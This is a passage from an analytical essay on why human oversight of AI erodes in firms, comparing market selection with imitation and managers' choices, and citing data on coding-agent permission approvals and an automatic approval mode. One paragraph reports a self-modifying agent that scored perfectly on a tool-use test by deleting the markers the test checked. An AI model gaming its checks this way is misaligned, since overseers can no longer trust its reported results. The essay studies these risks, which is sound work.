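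Controlling which AI systems exist is also different from overseeing what they do. An insurer might test ten AI models, choose the most obedient, and then let it decide claims without human review. The AI would be thoroughly domesticated, but the insurer would still count as a firm without human oversight. Human selection of AI systems therefore protects oversight only if the people choosing want systems that wait for approval, and it works against oversight if they prefer systems that don't need approval.

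Boudry and Friederich's doubts would mostly no longer apply if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. They could pass on their traits accurately and go through a round of selection in weeks or days, and their spread would not depend on firms winning customers.

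## How do copying and deliberate choice compare with selection in speed?

If 5 percent of the firms with human oversight drop it in a year, and no other firm adopts it, the share of firms with oversight in the running example falls by 2.5 points. Selection lowers it by 0.25 points in the same year. The 5 percent is an assumption, since nobody seems to have counted how many firms drop oversight each year. But the effect would equal that of selection even if only one in 200 of the firms with oversight dropped it.

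| Oversight share | Yearly loss to selection (s = 1%) | Yearly loss if 5% of overseeing firms drop it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 points | 4.5 points | 50 |
| 50% | 0.25 points | 2.5 points | 10 |
| 10% | 0.09 points | 0.5 points | 6 |

Decisions outweigh selection most while oversight is still common, because a manager can dismiss the reviewers without waiting for unsupervised rivals to take customers. With selection and the 5 percent rate together, the share with oversight would fall from 50 to 10 percent in about 27 years, compared with 219 under selection alone.

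The standing example also overstates the strength of selection. In real markets, a practice that lowers productivity by 1 percent seems to reduce growth by only 0.02 to 0.1 percentage points a year. If selection is that weak, the same decisions would remove 100 to 500 times as much as selection would at an even split.

Copying and deliberate choice both belong to the transmission term of the Price equation, which can also be positive. If more firms hired reviewers than dismissed them, oversight could increase despite selection against it. The speed and even the direction of change therefore depend mostly on what leads managers to switch.

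### Copying whoever grew faster

One possible reason to switch is that a rival without reviewers is doing better. The trouble is that growth says very little about reviewers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point difference in growth against a 30-point spread, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 1² ≈ 14,100

firm-years in each group. That is about twice the total given earlier, with which bad luck would still hide the difference roughly half the time. In a market of 1,000 firms split evenly, collecting the data would take 28 years. If oversight lowered growth by only 0.1 points, it would take 1.4 million firm-years in each group.

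Managers don't wait for statistical significance. Suppose every firm compares its growth last year with that of one randomly chosen rival, and copies the rival's practice if the rival grew faster. In comparisons between a firm with reviewers and one without, the firm without reviewers grew faster 50.9 percent of the time. Over the year, firms with 12.7 percent of the market drop oversight and firms with 12.3 percent adopt it, so the market share of firms with oversight falls by 0.47 percentage points. If luck didn't affect growth, the same rule would reduce that share by 25 percentage points in the first year.

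Noise makes this kind of copying about fifty times weaker, but copying is still nearly twice as fast as selection. However, a market where a quarter of firms change their practice every year is hard to imagine. If each firm made the comparison once a decade, copying would remove about 0.05 points a year, a fifth of what selection removes.

The near-cancellation also appears in a model of people choosing between working alone and working with AI. In Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, each person occasionally looks at another and copies that person's way of working with probability

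1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in payoff))

where β is how strongly people respond to payoffs. For small differences, this is about 1/2 plus β/4 times the difference. Suppose AI users earn D more on average. A person working alone who meets an AI user then switches with probability 1/2 + βD/4, and an AI user who meets someone working alone switches with probability 1/2 − βD/4. The halves cancel. If x is the fraction of people using AI, and people also switch at random with probability μ, the average change per round is

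(1 − μ) × (β/2) × x(1 − x) × D + μ(1 − 2x)

This is the weak-selection formula, and it has the same form as the formula for selection with random switching among firms, with (1 − μ)βD/2 in place of s. Imitation can therefore look exactly like selection in data on market shares, even when no firm grows or shrinks. Copying whichever firm grew faster corresponds to a β of about 3.8 when luck has a standard deviation of 30 points, and about 1.9 when the standard deviation is 60 points.

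Some kinds of copying don't slow down this way. Frigerio and colleagues find that if the chance of copying rises in proportion to the difference in payoff, noise in the comparison averages out. Likewise, when growth responds linearly to performance, luck doesn't change the expected speed of selection.

### Wages every month, losses once in twenty years

Managers' own accounts are a better source of information than rivals' growth. But reviewers' wages appear in those accounts every month, while the losses that reviewers prevent are rare, which can bias managers against oversight even where it is profitable.

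Suppose reviewers cost an insurer $1 million a year and prevent a $30 million loss that would otherwise have a 5 percent chance of occurring each year, saving an average of $1.5 million a year. After five years, 77 percent of insurers without reviewers will have had no such loss, and their managers will usually decide against hiring any. The other 23 percent will conclude that reviewers are worth far more than they are. The underestimates and overestimates cancel out in dollars, but more firms underestimate, and the share of firms with oversight depends on how many decide each way.

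Firms that already have reviewers learn even less from experience. If the reviewers do their job, nothing goes wrong, and the manager would see the same thing if there had never been any danger. Suppose that each year 20 percent of these firms dismiss their reviewers because nothing has gone wrong, while the 5 percent of unsupervised firms that suffer the loss hire some. Oversight then settles at about 20 percent of the market, even though it would save every firm half a million dollars a year on average. Selection favors the firms with reviewers in this example, but probably far too slowly to offset the dismissals.

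Pooling experience would help a lot. Twenty similar unsupervised firms, followed for five years, would suffer five of these losses on average, and the chance of seeing none is 0.6 percent. Counting disasters takes a hundred firm-years here, compared with the thousands needed to detect the difference in growth in the standing example. But someone would have to collect the cases, and firms have reasons not to disclose their worst mistakes.

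How people react to other people's disasters is also uncertain. In the survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, 70 percent of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving coding agents often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. This doesn't show that news of incidents makes anyone careless, but it is some evidence against the idea that publicity alone will correct the bias.

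### Selection, learning and search

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a companion to their model of AI lineages, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask how much faster than selection a population can adapt if its members learn. They compare three mechanisms. In each, the environment changes, and only a few individuals already behave in the way that now gives the fastest growth.

Under *Darwinian* evolution, individuals don't change, and the population adapts only because the better-adapted lineage grows faster. Under *Lamarckian* evolution, the other lineages also learn, closing a fraction λ of the remaining gap in each generation and passing the improvement on. *Agent-directed* evolution adds a search step before learning, in which the agent generates several variants of its behavior and an evaluator keeps the best one.

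Lo and Zhao measure progress by how much growth the population still loses through being badly adapted. Search always speeds up learning in this model. Learning beats selection in the long run if

λ > 1 − exp(−Δ)

where Δ is the growth advantage of the better-adapted lineage, in logarithms. In the standing example Δ is 0.01005, so the right-hand side is exactly 1 percent. Translated to firms, deliberate change is the faster process in the long run if more than 1 percent of the remaining firms with oversight drop it each year.

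In their numerical example, Δ is 0.081 and λ is 0.10, just above the threshold of 0.078. The lost growth falls to 1 percent of its initial value in about 145 generations with selection alone, 22 with learning, and 6.2 with learning and one variant per generation. With learning and ten variants per generation, it takes 3.9 generations.

The gap between 145 and 22 overstates how much faster learning is in general, since the long-run rates of selection and learning differ by only 30 percent. The better-adapted lineage starts as one individual in 10,000 and, by Lo and Zhao's approximation for rare lineages, takes ln(10,000)/0.081, or about 114, generations to become common. Selection doesn't face this delay in the standing example, where half the market has no oversight at the start.

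A more important problem for oversight is that the evaluator guiding the search may have the wrong target. In Lo and Zhao's analysis, the agent then approaches that target as quickly as it would have approached the right one, and more variants only get it there sooner. The evaluator's measure improves throughout. Their practical example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that modify their own code. One agent achieved a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on.

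An insurer might try twenty ways of handling claims and keep the one with the lowest cost this quarter. If rare losses don't show up in that quarter, the version it keeps will often be one without reviewers. Trying a hundred versions instead of twenty makes that more likely.

Selection can eventually correct the error, since it acts on what happens to each lineage and not on the evaluator's score. But the correction is slow when the evaluator's target is close to the best behavior. Suppose the best behavior in Lo and Zhao's model is to choose one of two actions 60 percent of the time, and the evaluator's target is 55 percent. The lineage with the best behavior then has an advantage of only 0.5 percent per generation, and would need about 860 generations to grow from a tenth of the population to nine tenths.

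The model assumes that learning always moves straight toward the target and that the better-adapted lineage never abandons its behavior. Managers are less consistent, so the times it gives don't reliably predict those in real markets. The condition on λ is more useful because it only compares two rates.

### When the cost of a choice arrives later

Copying can spread a practice before its effects appear, and by the time they do, going back may be difficult. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, this is because AI users gradually lose their skills, while people who work without AI keep theirs. The longer people have used AI, the less they gain from returning to unaided work. An opposing effect is that AI-assisted work becomes less original and less valuable as more people use AI.

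When the loss of skill is the stronger effect, the population can settle in either of two states, one with little AI use and high skill, the other with heavy AI use and low skill. In the simplest version, with the value of fully skilled human work set at 1, AI use stays low until its benefit reaches about 0.93, then jumps. It drops back only if the benefit falls to about 0.33.

That version gives everyone working alone the average skill of the population. In reality they would be better than average, because they have kept practicing. When the model tracks each person's skill, and skills adjust about as fast as people switch, the lock-in remains but is much weaker, with the two thresholds at about 0.96 and 0.79.

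The model describes individuals deciding whether to use AI, not firms deciding whether to check it, and it holds the quality of AI fixed. But review also depends on skill. If claims handlers forget how to judge a claim, an insurer that rehires reviewers gets worse review for the same money than it had before. So if a rise in reviewers' wages led the insurer to cut oversight, an equal fall might not bring it back.

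Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, model a different delayed harm. Light users take suggestions from AI but do most of the work themselves, while heavy users let it produce nearly everything. Heavy use gives better results on average but makes them more alike. People learn from the most skilled person they can find, so a group's progress depends on its outliers, and heavy users produce fewer of them. In one comparison of separate populations, the heavy users were ahead at first, but the light users overtook them after 18 generations.

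If anyone can copy anyone, the light users never get those 18 generations. People compare current skill, and because heavy use looks better today, it takes over the whole population. Light use can spread when people mostly copy members of their own group. In one simulation with three groups, it spread to all three when people copied within their group 85 percent of the time. In a larger set of runs with other settings, that share had to be above roughly 90 percent.

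Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support, and it concerns originality, which has a different benefit from catching errors. Its point about timing still applies to oversight. If oversight takes twenty years to show a benefit and firms copy each other every year, copying will determine whether oversight survives before the benefit appears. Barriers that slow copying, such as separate national markets, would give careful firms time to outperform others, but selection between groups would also have to be strong enough to favor them, and among firms it seems to be weak.

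### Selection inside the firm

Some of what looks like a firm's choice is selection among the units within it. Suppose an insurer has two claims teams of equal size, one with human reviewers and one without. The team without reviewers closes claims faster, so the insurer moves work to it. Over a year that team grows by a tenth and the other shrinks by a tenth. The share of the insurer's work under human oversight falls from 50 to 45 percent, although neither team has changed how it works.

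If every insurer in the market does the same, none gains or loses market share. The Price equation for firms then has a selection term of zero and a transmission term of −5 points. If we apply the equation to teams instead, selection accounts for all 5 points, twenty times what selection among firms removes in the standing example.

The nested form of the equation keeps the levels apart. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, writes it for organizations that employ both people and AI agents. The change in average performance, multiplied by average fitness, is the sum of

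- the covariance of fitness and performance between groups,
- the average covariance within groups among people,
- the average covariance within groups among AI agents,
- two cross terms, which pair people's fitness with AI agents' performance and the reverse.

Fitness here means whatever lets a group, person or agent expand its role. For a person it might be promotion or a bigger budget, and for an AI agent it might be more computing power or more frequent use. If the groups are firms, everything after the first line is part of the transmission term in the ordinary Price equation for firms.

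Harré gives reasons to expect the third line to change quickly. A company can copy a successful agent at once, update it far faster than people learn new skills, and use it in any number of places, while only one employee can get a given promotion. He notes that the covariance can also be negative, for instance if a company limits its most capable systems because it worries about controlling them.

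The cross terms follow if each unit is a person paired with an AI agent, and the pair's fitness and performance are the sums of its members'. If a firm counts people and agents separately, the Price equation instead has a term for the difference between the two types, which would include the replacement of people by agents. Harré's version has no term for agents or people who change their own behavior. He leaves open how to measure the cross terms in real organizations, so for now the equation classifies changes but doesn't give their rate.

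In the manufacturing studies, most productivity growth came from changes within firms. Some of that growth could come from selection among teams, machines and methods, so weak selection between firms doesn't imply weak selection inside them.

### How quickly users stop approving

The best recent data on people giving up oversight come from programmers, whose coding agents ask for permission before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had created a standing rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 1 percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

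At that pace, the share of users with such a rule rises by 0.25 points in about two days. Selection in the standing example takes a year to move the oversight share that far. The two shares measure different things, since a user who lets one program run freely may still check everything else, and the count includes hobbyists as well as firms. But the difference in speed is so large that this hardly matters.

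People also use automatic approval more as they gain experience. An earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Some of them have probably moved from approving each step to watching and interrupting, which still counts as human oversight if they interrupt before the action takes effect.

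Software practitioners' reasons for overseeing agents less closely have little to do with competitors. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. Nearly a third paid less attention once an agent had worked reliably several times. Interviewees cited deadlines and having more requests than anyone could read. One said that stopping to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". However, about three quarters of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests.

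Wu and colleagues found the same strain in code review, where 69 percent of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. They also found that differences between developers explained 28 percent of the variation in how much freedom developers gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work explained 2 percent. If the same is true inside firms, a company's oversight could change whenever its staff does, without any decision by management.

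Evidence from firms is more limited and comes mostly from Anthropic, a seller. It describes four companies that use *auto mode*, in which an automated check replaces most requests for permission. Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted it because engineers tired of the requests were starting to bypass the checks. Nuro, a self-driving company, uses it to run research agents overnight. At Nuro and Adobe, people still review the finished code, so oversight has moved from each action to the final result.

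The oversight these firms gave up may not have been very useful. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their permission requests. They stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, while the automated check stopped 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent to about 5 percent after fifty requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. The programmer and blogger Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behavior, but points out that the automated check would still let through 11 percent of the dangerous actions.

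Anthropic reports that users on its business plans who adopted auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests, though they may have been more productive to begin with. A manager can see a gain of that size within weeks but would need much longer to notice any change in the rate of disasters.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, except for users who had already chosen another setting. Any customer can switch it off, but many people leave defaults alone, so one supplier's decision could change the practice of thousands of firms in the same month. The whole change would fall in the transmission term of the Price equation for those firms, even though most of their managers had made no decision.
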